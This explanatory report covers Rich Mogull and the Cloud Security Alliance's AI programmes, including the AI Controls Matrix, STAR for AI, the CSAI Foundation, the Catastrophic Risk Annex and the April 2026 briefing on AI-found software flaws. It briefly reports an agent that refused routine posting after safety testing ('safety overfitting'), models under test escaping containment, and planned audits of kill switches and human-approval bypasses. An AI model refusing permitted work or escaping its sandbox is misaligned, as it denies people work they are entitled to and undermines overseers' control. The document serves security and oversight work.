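# Rich Mogull and the Cloud Security Alliance's work on AI

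## Who is Rich Mogull, and what is his job at the Cloud Security Alliance?

Rich Mogull is a security analyst who specialises in cloud computing, which means renting computing power and storage over the internet instead of running one's own machines. Since the autumn of 2025 he has been Chief Analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit membership body that publishes security guidance and runs training and certification, first for cloud computing and now also for AI. The CSA launched its main AI programme, the AI Safety Initiative, in December 2023, when Mogull worked at a security company and contributed to the CSA from outside. In April 2026 he co-wrote the CSA's briefing on software flaws found by AI.

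### The Cloud Security Alliance

In November 2008 Jim Reavis, now the CSA's chief executive, urged security executives at a talk in Las Vegas to start work on securing the cloud. He and Nils Puhlmann outlined a mission for a new body, and dozens of volunteers produced its first paper for the 2009 RSA Conference, a big annual security industry event, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *History*. Volunteers still lead the working groups behind its research. The CSA says its members range from large cloud providers and AI companies to startups and the businesses that buy from them. It calls its research vendor-neutral, but vendors are among its members, and a company can belong to the organisation that lists its security assessments.

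The CSA's products are easy to confuse, but a hospital moving its patient records to a cloud provider could use each for a different purpose. Its security staff can get advice from the Security Guidance, the CSA's general handbook of cloud security practice. Because advice is hard to check, the CSA also publishes the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of specific requirements that anyone can use to assess a provider. The provider can answer a questionnaire based on the list and post its answers in a public registry called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), where the hospital can read them. At STAR's Level 1 the provider assesses itself, and at Level 2 an outside auditor assesses it. One of the hospital's engineers can also take an exam for the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge (CCSK), which certifies only that engineer's knowledge.

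Both people and AI systems confuse these. In a file that helps AI agents navigate its website, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) tells them not to describe a Level 1 listing as CSA certification, and adds that a personal credential doesn't affect an organisation's place in the registry. The CSA has since built the same tools for AI, with the AI Controls Matrix as the list of requirements and the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) as the certificate for individuals.

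### AI security, AI safety and the vocabulary of software flaws

AI security and AI safety are different jobs, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intention: a safe AI system avoids causing harm that nobody intended, and a secure one withstands deliberate attacks. The paper compares this to sending a message down a noisy line. A checksum (a short number computed from the text) will expose errors caused by noise, but an eavesdropper who alters the message can recompute the checksum, so protecting against deliberate changes requires a secret key. Similarly, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, while one that writes malicious code because an attacker slipped it hidden instructions has a security problem. In everyday use, AI security also includes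 defending ordinary software against attackers who use AI, which is the sense that matters most for the April 2026 briefing. Some cases involve both safety and security. When an AI model under test breaks into somebody else's computers, perhaps no person meant any harm, but the owner has still been attacked.

The name of the CSA's AI Safety Initiative blurs the distinction between AI safety and AI security. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Huang (2024), a co-chair of two of the initiative's working groups, explained that its first publications would concentrate on security and that covering safety as well was a long-term aim.

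A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner does not want, such as handing over a list of passwords. The attacker still has to work out how to use the flaw, and a method that works is called an exploit. The software's maker can fix the flaw with a patch, a correction to the program that protects only the people who install it. A zero-day is a flaw the maker does not know about, so no patch exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. If an attacker has an exploit for a zero-day, everyone who runs the affected software is exposed. After a patch is released, only the machines without it remain exposed, though a large organisation can still have a great many of them.

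### From Gartner to FireMon

According to *Rich Mogull*, his staff biography at the Cloud Security Alliance, Mogull worked as a systems administrator, web developer and consultant before spending seven years at Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, where he was a research vice president on the security team. He then founded Securosis, a small security research firm whose website dates from August 2006 (Mogull and Farris, *Changes 2026*, 2026).

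Securosis licensed its papers to security companies, which created an obvious risk of bias. To counter this, it wrote its drafts publicly on its blog, where anyone could object, and took no money until the paper was finished. A company that disliked the result could refuse to pay, and Securosis could still publish the paper.

DisruptOps, a software company, grew out of a Securosis project. In October 2018, with $2.5 million from investors, it launched a product that automated the security of customers' cloud accounts. The CSA's biography says Mogull founded the company, but Dark Reading's *Startup Spun Out of Securosis Secures $2.5 Million Seed Investment* (2018) credits the idea to him and two other Securosis principals, Mike Rothman and Adrian Lane, and names Jody Brazil as chief executive. Brazil had earlier co-founded FireMon, whose software manages firewall rules and other network security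 policies. FireMon (2021) announced on 8 September 2021 that it had bought DisruptOps, and Mogull became FireMon's senior vice president of cloud security. The Org's *Rich Mogull*, a profile in an online staff directory, dates that job from April 2022 to September 2025.

Mogull was also working for the CSA from very early on. The Cloud Security Alliance (2009) named him and Glenn Brunette as the editors of an early edition of the Security Guidance. He later designed the training course for the CCSK, a certificate the CSA created in 2010. The course is a broad, fairly short introduction. The Cloud Security Alliance listed the 2024 self-paced online version at ten hours, covering twelve subject areas from access management to incident response.

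Mogull's other large contribution was the Cloud Security Maturity Model, which he and Rothman first released in 2020. A maturity model describes what a security programme looks like at each stage from beginner to expert, so an organisation can identify its stage and choose what to improve next. Version 2.0 sorts cloud security into 12 categories and adds about 100 objectives, each paired where possible with a technical check a company can run on its Amazon cloud accounts. Mogull argued for the model in Securosis' *Check out the shiny new Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0!* (2024), saying that security teams had plenty of tools but did not know where to start. He also warned that not every organisation can or should reach the top level.

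When version 2.0 of the model came out, Mogull was an outside expert working with the CSA, and he had a commercial employer. According to the credits, Securosis developed this version with IANS Research, where Mogull was on the faculty, and "in cooperation with" the CSA, which ran a public review of the draft. FireMon then built a free dashboard for the model into Cloud Defense, a product that Mogull managed. He disclosed both connections in the post and joked about his bias.

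### Version 5 of the Security Guidance

The same was true a few months later, when the handbook he had helped edit in 2009 reached its fifth version. The Cloud Security Alliance published *Security Guidance for Critical Areas of Focus in Cloud Computing v5* (2024) on 15 July 2024, seven years after version 4 and fourteen months before Mogull's appointment.

Mogull's biography at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) calls him the "primary author" of the *CSA Security Guidance for Critical Areas of Focus in Cloud Computing*. The acknowledgements on the handbook's home page list two lead authors, Mike Rothman and Rich Mogull, in that order, and two editors, Larry Hughes and Jackie Donnelly. They also thank three other contributors by name and a larger group of volunteers. "Lead author, with Rothman" is therefore the safer description, and Mogull uses "lead author" himself. The credits cover the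 handbook as a whole, so they don't show who wrote the passages on AI.

Those passages were new. Version 4 had not mentioned AI at all, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *New Cloud Security Guidance from CSA* (2024). In version 5, AI and Zero Trust (an approach in which a network trusts no user or device merely for being inside it) took the place of material on mobile data and internet-connected gadgets. AI did not get a chapter to itself. It comes up in three of the twelve:

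- The chapter on security monitoring covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or code, as a help to the people who watch a company's cloud systems for signs of attack.
- The chapter on workloads, meaning the programs that a company runs in the cloud, treats an AI system as one more thing to protect. One of its recommended measures is adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs so that it learns to resist them.
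- The last chapter, on related technologies, discusses AI next to Zero Trust and the management of threats and vulnerabilities, where machine learning can pick out unusual activity.

In the CSA's chapter summaries, AI is both a tool for defenders and an asset they need to protect. The summaries don't yet describe AI that attacks systems or finds zero-days on its own, which became the subject of the briefing less than two years later. Nearly all the AI material in the summaries is about AI security, as Lin and colleagues define the term. Reavis nonetheless promoted the matching edition of the CCSK, released at the same time, as offering "substantial coverage of GenAI safety", which is typical of how loosely the industry uses "safety".

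When version 5 of the handbook appeared, it was the main source for the CCSK exam. The CSA has since written a separate study guide, and candidates can now pass without reading the handbook.

### The Chief Analyst post

Mogull (2025), in *Why I'm Joining CSA*, announced his appointment on the CSA's blog on 16 September 2025, calling it the end of a "15-year interview process". However, Martin (2026), in *From Cloud to AI*, an account of an interview with Mogull, says he joined in October 2025, as does The Org. Most likely he announced the job a few weeks before he took it up full time, although he signed the post as Chief Analyst and offered his services to members "starting immediately". RSA Conference's *Rich Mogull* page shows his CSA title above a presentation of 28 April 2025, but he was still at FireMon that April, and the conference has evidently updated his biography since.

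Mogull describes an analyst's job as talking to as many people as possible, doing hands-on research and condensing the results into practical advice. CSA members could book "Ask an Analyst" calls with him for confidential help with a decision. His example questions include how to arrange a company's Amazon accounts, how to build a cloud security team and how to adopt the most advanced AI models safely. He was also putting together an Analyst Council of experienced security professionals to share the work, saying that he didn't know everything himself.

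For the other half of the job, Mogull committed to turning what he learned from members into free public research. He called this the most exciting part of the move because he would no longer be limited to "writing research people pay for". He had spent two decades on licensed papers and vendor products, so the move also changed who pays him. His calls with members stay private, so outsiders see only what he chooses to publish from them.

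The announcement mentions AI twice, in the sample question about advanced models and among Mogull's reasons for joining. He writes that he had felt it was time to do more because cloud computing was now everywhere and new threats were having real effects just as "yet another incredibly disruptive technology (AI)" arrived. He also mentions older work that organisations still have to finish, such as securing the systems they already run. When Martin interviewed him in 2026, he said that security practices designed for a company's own machines had fitted the cloud badly, and that he thought the same thing was happening with AI. The comparison explains well enough why a cloud specialist would take up AI, but it works best for AI that a company adopts, and attackers can also use AI against companies that haven't adopted it.

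The announcement does not mention the AI Safety Initiative or give Mogull a role in it. Neither does the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Staff* page, which lists him only as Chief Analyst. The Cloud Security Alliance names two staff research analysts, Josh Buker and Ryan Gifford, among the leaders of its AI Safety Working Group, and Ken Huang as a co-chair.

The advisory part of Mogull's job soon grew into a product. On 18 March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced three new tiers of corporate membership, in which its analysts assess a member's security, draw up a plan for cloud, AI and Zero Trust, and report on progress each year. Mogull had spent years as a consultant helping clients apply the CSA's frameworks one at a time, and he told Martin that he wanted a way to support more organisations. The research remains free, but companies that join at the higher tiers get the closest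 help in using it.

He also began an AI version of his earlier maturity model. The AI Security Maturity Model covers the security of AI models, the infrastructure beneath them and the agents that use them, with measurable targets for each. By April 2026 it was in final review, after 60 reviewers had sent more than 600 comments. *Bridging the Gap* (Shimel, 2026), another interview with Mogull, presents it as one of the CSA's two major AI security initiatives, alongside the CSAI Foundation, the public-interest foundation that the CSA set up for its AI work.

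Mogull kept Securosis open when he joined the CSA. Rothman left in 2025, and the cloud security specialist Chris Farris has since joined as a consultant. In July 2026 Mogull and Farris wrote that the firm would keep posting drafts of its research for public comment, so Mogull can now publish through both the CSA and his own blog.

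## What is the Alliance's AI Safety Initiative, and what has it published?

The AI Safety Initiative is the CSA's programme of working groups, guidance and credentials for AI. The CSA launched it on 12 December 2023 in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). More than 1,500 experts had already joined, the most for any project in the CSA's 14 years, and Caleb Sima, a security industry veteran, chaired the initiative.

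The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, had a smaller role. Its experts joined the wider coalition, along with academics and people from other governments. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, endorsed the launch, but the CSA did not list the agency as a partner.

By then, four working groups on technology and risk, governance and compliance, controls, and organisational responsibilities had begun to meet. They were to write free guidelines, first on generative AI. The CSA also planned from the start to offer credentials for professionals and certification for organisations.

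### What "safety" meant at the launch

The CSA said it wanted to help customers deploy AI "in a safe, ethical, and compliant manner" while preparing for much more powerful systems. Security executives at three of the partner companies supplied statements. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, wrote that "Security is the foundation of trustworthy, safe, and responsible AI". Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief security officer, came closest to addressing safety in a broader sense than security, describing the company's systems as designed to be harmless and looking ahead to more advanced AI.

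The CSA had published its first AI paper, *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, four months earlier. According to Mackie (2023) in *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Safety Effort*, the paper described how attackers could use a chatbot to scout a network, write phishing messages and produce malicious code that keeps changing its form. It also covered prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model malicious instructions. It gave no specific guidelines for using chatbots securely, but the CSA promised a follow-up.

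At the launch, "safety" mostly meant keeping attackers out and helping companies follow the rules. The initiative also aimed to prevent unintended harm, which is what Lin and colleagues mean by safety, but little of its early work addressed this.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The initiative's central product is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a spreadsheet of security and governance requirements, called controls, for organisations that build or use AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) had 243 controls. The current version, 1.1, came out in June 2026 and has 247 controls in 18 subject areas, or domains, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026).

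The matrix includes all of the Cloud Controls Matrix, so a company that already meets the cloud requirements can build on that work. Only one domain, Model Security, is new. Its 13 controls address threats such as corrupted models and the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The other AI-specific controls are in the older domains.

According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the material packaged with the matrix is at least as important as the extra controls. That material includes a 320-question questionnaire, guides to implementing and auditing the controls, and comparisons with other frameworks.

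Bregkou reports that 50 of the matrix's 247 controls have a full match in the EU AI Act, 112 have a partial match and 85 have none, largely because the Act does not prescribe things like data-centre security or encryption. These figures do not show how much of the Act the matrix covers, so a company that met every control could not conclude from them that it complied with the Act.

The matrix most closely matches a German catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services, with 210 controls matched in full. The weakest match, with 18, is the risk guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Bregkou says this is because the matrix has more in common with other lists of security controls than with frameworks about risk or regulation.

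The CSA divides the duties among five roles. A model provider trains and distributes the model, an application provider builds a product on it, and an AI customer uses that product. A cloud provider hosts the system, and an "orchestrated service provider" runs the platform that connects models to a company's other systems.

The same control can require quite different work from each of them. One control, AIS-11, reads in full: "Establish security boundaries for agents." An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs or making purchases. Under Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor asks:

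- whether the model can plan actions or call other software
- how well its refusals and output filters work
- whether the provider has told its customers about the limits
- whether the provider monitors for misuse.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* turns the same control into questions about the customer's company policy, staff training, approval of new tools and monitoring of their internal use. The application provider, which sits between the two, is responsible for its own infrastructure and the product it sells.

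The division is not always clear. Another control, AIS-13, requires organisations to run AI tools and plugins in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they can't reach critical systems. The customer's version of the auditing guide names the application provider as the party being audited and includes questions about plugin marketplaces and documentation for developers. The CSA seems to have reused the application provider's text, so a customer's auditor must work out which parts apply.

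### One control from its text to an outside audit

Control A&A-01 requires an organisation to have policies for auditing its systems and to review them at least once a year, or after a significant change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives a sample question that fits this control: "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A model provider answers it, justifies the answer and supplies evidence.

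The provider can then submit the completed questionnaire to STAR for AI, which extends the CSA's STAR registry to AI. The CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the options. Level 1 is a self-assessment, to which the provider can add an automated check called Valid-AI-ted. The check earns a badge but involves no outside auditor. The CSA's page nonetheless lists the result as "STAR for AI Level 1 certification".

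For A&A-01 at Level 2, the provider must support a "yes" on the questionnaire with a dated document that has a person's name on it. Under the auditing guide, the outside auditor must confirm that the provider has a policy written for its models, identify the senior manager who approved it, and look for records of staff training. The auditor also checks that the policy covers automatic updates and retraining, and when the provider last reviewed it.

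This is a real improvement on self-assessment, but A&A-01 covers paperwork, and a provider could pass it with a badly behaved model. The sandboxing control deals much more directly with the model. For that control, the auditor obtains an inventory of the provider's components, including its model evaluation environments, and checks a sample of them for limits on network access and evidence of containment tests. Those checks are directly relevant to incidents in which a model under test escapes and reaches other systems. Under the same guide, auditors also look at filters for harmful output and at alignment testing, so the guide covers some safety in the broader sense, though under a security heading.

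The meaning of a Level 2 listing has changed since the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened the level on 20 November 2025. The first companies to achieve it were Microsoft and Zendesk, a maker of customer service software. Applicants needed a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. As the Cloud Security Alliance explained when it launched the scheme, Zendesk had submitted that certificate with a self-assessment against the matrix. Zendesk then had to wait for the automated scoring engine. An outside body had therefore certified how Zendesk managed AI, but Zendesk itself had supplied the answers about individual controls.

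The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* described this as an "initial version" for use while assessment methods developed. The CSA now offers routes that extend an existing ISO certificate, or a SOC 2 report (a common type of security audit in the US), with an independent assessment against the matrix. It is worth checking the date and route of a Level 2 listing before relying on it.

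### TAISE

The CSA developed the course for TAISE, its certificate for individuals, with Northeastern University. The course is meant to teach professionals how to manage AI risks, apply safety controls and lead their organisation's adoption of AI.

In 2026 the CSA announced three more tracks: TAISE CxO for executives, TAISE Agentic for security practitioners working with agents, and TAISE Compass for high school students. It also began adapting the method to certify AI agents themselves, with adversarial tests instead of coursework.

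In that experiment, one agent refused to post to a community website after repeated safety testing, though it had done so routinely for weeks. Reavis called this "safety overfitting" in an April 2026 post, *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*. This is an anecdote about a single agent, but a list of defences against attackers could easily miss this kind of failure.

### The CSAI Foundation

On 23 March 2026, at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) moved this work into the CSAI Foundation, a new US tax-exempt charity, or 501(c)(3). The CSA described the foundation as the next stage of the AI Safety Initiative, which had by then produced more than 30 research papers as well as the matrix, STAR for AI and TAISE.

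Reavis (2026), in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, a March post with the same main title, argued that written guidance was no longer enough once agents could act by themselves, and that the CSA had to start operating the systems that check them. The foundation began with six programmes. A list on the CSAI Foundation's website now has seven:

- **AI Risk Observatory:** monitoring of agents in use and the risks they create.
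- **Agentic Best Practices:** guidance on agents' identities, permissions and payments.
- **Education & Credentialing:** TAISE and related training.
- **CxO Trust:** meetings and briefings for security chiefs and other executives.
- **Global Assurance & Trust:** STAR for AI and its automated checks.
- **Future Forward Initiatives:** experimental work, including the certification of agents and the Catastrophic Risk Annex.
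- **AI Resilience Center of Excellence:** ways to contain AI agents and recover data and systems, added in August 2026.

Some of the foundation's descriptions of its work are overstated. In April, Reavis wrote that the foundation could now issue entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for AI-specific flaws. On the same day, the CSA said in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) that its authorisation initially covered flaws in its own software tools.

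Much of the foundation's backing comes from security companies. Rubrik, which sells data backup and security products, is lead benefactor of the AI Resilience Center, whose launch SecurityInfoWatch reported on 3 August in *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Resilience Center Of Excellence* (2026). The foundation also calls Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler "Vanguard members". It describes itself as both independent and an initiative of the CSA, and Reavis calls it the CSA's 501(c)(3) "arm". It can be understood as a separate legal body that remains close to its parent, the CSA.

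### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Catastrophic Risk Annex will extend the matrix to disasters such as people losing control of a powerful AI system. This is AI safety in a much fuller sense than at the 2023 launch. The CSA announced the project on 29 April 2026 with support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work. Daniele Catteddu, the CSA's chief technology officer, and John Yeoh, its chief scientific officer, lead the project, according to CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*.

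The plan is to turn each fear into something an auditor can test. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) suggests that auditors might try to bypass a step that requires human approval, check that a kill switch still works under pressure, or test whether limits on an agent's actions stop it from escalating to something unsafe. Specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security are to write the controls. Reavis says they will score the controls by the Delphi method, in which experts give judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers.

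The first timetable set aside June to September 2026 for writing the controls and October to December for working out how to test them. Pilot audits with AI labs, cloud providers and other companies would follow in the first half of 2027, then public registry entries and a report by the end of that year. When the plan appeared, Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) noted that it contained no specific control text. The foundation's later project page extends the drafting into 2027 but keeps the finish date of December 2027.

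Pilot audits can show whether a safeguard works in the situations auditors think to try, and a failed kill-switch test would be well worth knowing about. The audits are a weaker guide to catastrophic risks, because the CSA itself describes these as the least probable and auditors have no past cases to check their tests against.

### Should members help write the rules?

One argument for an industry-funded standard-setter is that many of the people who know how AI systems fail work for the companies that build or secure them. Reavis argues that every organisation needs a vendor-neutral framework for agents and that no single company or institution could produce one. Such a standard-setter can also work quickly. The CSA published the first matrix 19 months after launching the initiative and revised it within a year. In 2026 Phil Venables, who had backed the 2023 launch as Google Cloud's security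 chief, said the foundation's quick work complemented that of standards bodies. The matrix is also free, which matters to small companies.

An obvious objection is that members help write the rules they are assessed against. Microsoft was a founding partner of the initiative and then one of the first two organisations to reach Level 2. On the day of the award, Vaiti (2025) promoted it as "a new benchmark for AI governance" in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*. Smaller companies benefit too. Precize advertised that it was a named contributor to the matrix in *Cloud Security Alliance’s brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)*. Vanta, a corporate member, donated a specification for controlling agents' actions, and the specification's founder still leads its development as chair of the CSA working group.

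None of this shows that a company shaped a control to benefit itself. Bias seems more likely to come from omissions, because members have little reason to propose a requirement that they would all fail, and outsiders may never notice that it is missing.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* stresses that the matrix is "consensus-based" and applies to every provider. The CSA can also point to the outside audits at Level 2 and the public registry. Consensus helps stop one vendor from tilting a rule towards its own product, but it does little against an interest that all the vendors share. Outside auditors don't solve this either, because they assess companies against the rules as written. When a control is as short as the one on agents, much depends on the auditing guide and the auditor's judgement.

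Funding is less of a problem for the Annex because a philanthropic funder is paying for it. Authorship is still a problem because the foundation's Executive Advisory Committee includes people from leading AI labs, and its members can join the group that writes the controls. AI labs are also among the intended subjects of the pilot audits.

### Which documents speak for the CSA, and which name Mogull

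The initiative's documents vary widely in authority. The most carefully reviewed come from working groups, where volunteers write a draft and the CSA invites public comments before publishing the final version, a process it calls open peer review. In 2024, for example, the AI Governance & Compliance Working Group drafted guidance on auditing AI systems, which SecurityInfoWatch covered in *Cloud Security Alliance issues comprehensive guidelines for auditing AI systems* (2024).

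In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) listed two more papers as still in open peer review. One was about organising a security team around AI. The other was about running a permanent operation to find and fix software flaws, and was a collaboration with Qualys, which sells tools for that work. By November the foundation listed both as published. Public comment can catch mistakes, but that depends on who comments, and it still matters which vendor helped with a paper.

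The AI Safety Initiative's name also appears on notes labelled "AI-assisted Rapid Research", some of which are about AI models escaping their tests. Some of the notes include a statement that they had no official CSA review. They can be a quick introduction to a recent incident, but it would be wrong to cite one as the CSA's considered position.

The CSA did not mention Mogull in its announcements of the initiative in 2023, when he was still an outside contributor, or of the foundation in March 2026, six months after he announced his appointment as Chief Analyst. He is not a leader of the Catastrophic Risk Annex. For version 1.1 of the matrix, Bregkou thanks the Security Controls Catalog Working Group without naming individuals, so it is unclear whether Mogull contributed. The August 2026 release does not name him either, although it presents the new research as building on the April briefing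 he co-wrote.

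## What did the April 2026 briefing on AI-found flaws advise, and has it held up?

In April 2026, Mogull and his co-authors warned companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* that AI would soon find software flaws faster than they could install the fixes. By December, the number of flaws found and patches released had risen sharply, as predicted. Attacks had increased far less, and the briefing's claims about how fast attackers strike look exaggerated.

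### Mythos, Glasswing and a weekend of writing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mogull (2026) explained in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* that the model's ability to find flaws came with its skill at writing secure code, and that Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool.

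Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to selected infrastructure providers, software companies and open-source maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after freely available code) so they could fix their own products first. The programme included about 40 vendors and projects when the briefing came out.

The CSA published the first draft on 12 April, five days after the announcement. According to the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation that released the draft jointly with the CSA, more than 60 contributors produced it in a single weekend and more than 250 chief information security officers (CISOs) reviewed it. The CSA's own community of CISOs also worked on it, as did the AI security conference [un]prompted and the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance.

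Gadi Evron led the work, with Mogull and Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer at SANS, as co-authors. The contributing authors included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, as well as Jen Easterly and Phil Venables, who had both backed the AI Safety Initiative in 2023. The paper does not record who wrote which part, so no particular recommendation can be credited to Mogull.

Evron advises the CSA as its CISO-in-residence for AI and is also chief executive of Knostic, a security company. Sounil Yu, a contributing author, is Knostic's chief technology officer. Knostic presents the briefing on the same page as advertisements for its products that protect AI agents and coding assistants. The briefing recommends a free Knostic tool by name, and one of its 11 actions is to protect AI agents. It also names tools from other organisations, and hundreds of outsiders saw the text, so it is hardly a disguised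 advertisement, but readers deciding what to buy should know about the connection.

The latest version dates from 1 May. Like the first draft, it has 13 risks and 11 actions, and the authors still label both tables as drafts. They added several events from the intervening weeks:

- Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had found 271 flaws in it with Mythos, though only three warranted CVE entries.
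- Developers were removing code from Linux, the open-source operating system, because they feared what AI would find in it.
- A startup had launched a website that used publicly available models to create exploits for catalogued flaws.

The authors also cited OpenAI's quick release of GPT-5.5 as evidence that other models would soon match Mythos.

### Why attackers would gain first

The argument starts from the premise that AI makes it quick and easy to find a flaw and turn it into an exploit, which used to take an expert days or weeks. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. That is a huge increase, but it comes from one benchmark that Anthropic ran itself.

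AI also helps software makers write patches, but every organisation still has to find the affected machines, test the patch and install it without breaking anything. AI speeds up that work much less. Each patch also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and AI makes that comparison faster. The briefing concludes that attackers will gain more than defenders in the near term.

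Glasswing could only lessen this, because most organisations that build important software were outside it. The briefing also predicted that rival models would match Mythos within months, and that freely downloadable ones would do so within six months to a year.

The briefing presents Mythos as the latest step in a trend. In June 2025 XBOW, an autonomous system, topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a site that ranks people by the flaws they report. That August, entrants in a US government competition found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. In November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to run attacks on about 30 targets. By February 2026 Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Reports of flaws to Linux's maintainers rose from two a week to ten. Many of the early reports described flaws that AI had made up, but the later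 ones were real.

The briefing is less careful about speed. It variously puts the time from flaw to attack at under a day, at hours and at minutes, partly because the figures cover different intervals. Some run from discovery to a working exploit, and others from public disclosure to a confirmed attack. The under-a-day figure comes from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how quickly flaws are exploited. SANS reports it as an average, down from 2.3 years in 2019.

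According to an appendix, faster exploits had not yet caused a proportional increase in damage, and many of the worst recent incidents involved stolen passwords, deception or compromised suppliers. The executive summary leaves out this important qualification, so a busy executive could easily miss it.

### Thirteen risks and eleven actions

The briefing's risk register rates five risks as critical, seven as high and one as medium. The critical risks are faster exploits, defenders who don't use AI, unprotected AI agents, slow detection and response, and outdated risk estimates. The high risks include incomplete lists of a company's systems, networks that let an intruder move freely, and legal liability for failing to use AI tools that could have found a flaw. The medium risk is AI hype, which could lead security teams to dismiss the threat or waste their attention.

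The 11 actions come with deadlines, which the authors admit may be unrealistic.

| Action | Start | Complete within |
|---|---|---|
| Have AI agents review the company's own code | This week | Ongoing |
| Require security staff to use AI agents | This week | Ongoing |
| Set up a group to approve new defences quickly | This week | 6 months |
| Prepare for continuous patching | This week | 45 days |
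| Update risk estimates and reports | This week | 45 days |
| Protect the company's AI agents | This month | 45 days |
| List all systems and shut down unneeded ones | This month | 90 days |
| Strengthen networks and logins | This month | 6 months |
| Set traps that reveal intruders | Next 90 days | 6 months |
| Automate the response to attacks | Next 90 days | 12 months |
| Set up VulnOps | Next 6 months | 12 months |

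VulnOps, short for vulnerability operations, is the most ambitious item. Evron, Schneier and Heather Adkins, Google's CISO, had proposed it in October 2025. Many companies hire testers to look for flaws every few months and then work through the report. A VulnOps team would instead use AI to search all the time, in the company's own code and in software it buys, and automate as much of the fixing as possible. The CSAI Foundation has since developed the idea further.

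Much of the remaining advice is old. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. Egress filtering blocks unexpected outgoing connections, which many attacks need to fetch tools or send back stolen data. Multi-factor authentication requires more than a password. These measures help even when nobody knows about the flaw, because they limit what an attacker can do with it. Mogull had cited good evidence for this in his own post. Mythos found many flaws in the core of Linux, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them remotely, because of years of added protections. It did succeed in attacks that started with some access to the machine.

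The advice on AI agents carries more risk. The briefing advises every security team to use them, for checking patches and collecting audit evidence as well as for reading code, and says that voluntary schemes don't overcome cultural resistance. It also describes agents as privileged and "insecure by default". If a company starts using agents this week and takes 45 days to secure them, it will spend several weeks adding powerful software that it can't yet protect.

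The briefing recommends extra staff, reserve capacity and mental health support for security teams, because experienced people are scarce and take years to train. These teams face more reports of flaws and more new code at a time when many of their members worry that AI will replace them.

The briefing includes a ready-made 90-day plan that a CISO can take to the board to get funding for all this. It covers staffing, AI tools, stronger infrastructure, faster purchasing, new response plans and regular progress reports. One of its talking points is that the changes will "return risk to pre-Mythos levels". A CISO would do well to leave that line out, because nothing in the briefing supports it and the briefing elsewhere calls the acceleration permanent.

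### Four urgent flaws in one week

Suppose an insurer learns of four serious flaws on the same day. The first is in the gateway employees use to log in from home, and attackers are already exploiting it. The second is in the browser on 3,000 laptops, and the third is in an open-source library inside the insurer's claims software. The fourth is in an old document scanner whose maker has gone out of business, so there will be no patch.

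If the insurer has an up-to-date inventory, it knows within minutes where all four are and who is responsible for them. The team starts with the gateway because it faces the internet and is under attack. Managers have already agreed how much downtime they will accept in an emergency, so the team can patch it that evening without waiting for a meeting. AI agents help test the browser update on a few laptops before the team sends it to the rest. The team moves the scanner to an isolated part of the network.

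The library is the hardest case. Companies often wait before installing a new release of a library, in case an attacker has tampered with it. The briefing acknowledges that this delay conflicts with patching quickly, and leaves the choice to the company. The insurer might restrict the claims software's outgoing connections and spend a day checking the new release.

By Thursday the same few engineers may have worked three late nights, so the briefing advises keeping spare capacity and rehearsing for several serious incidents in one week. It also suggests checking any plan against the fastest security change the company has actually made in the past year. If that change took three weeks, the insurer won't patch its gateway on Monday evening.

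### Many more flaws and slightly more attacks

The forecast of more flaws was right. In mid-November, Loupia (2026) reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

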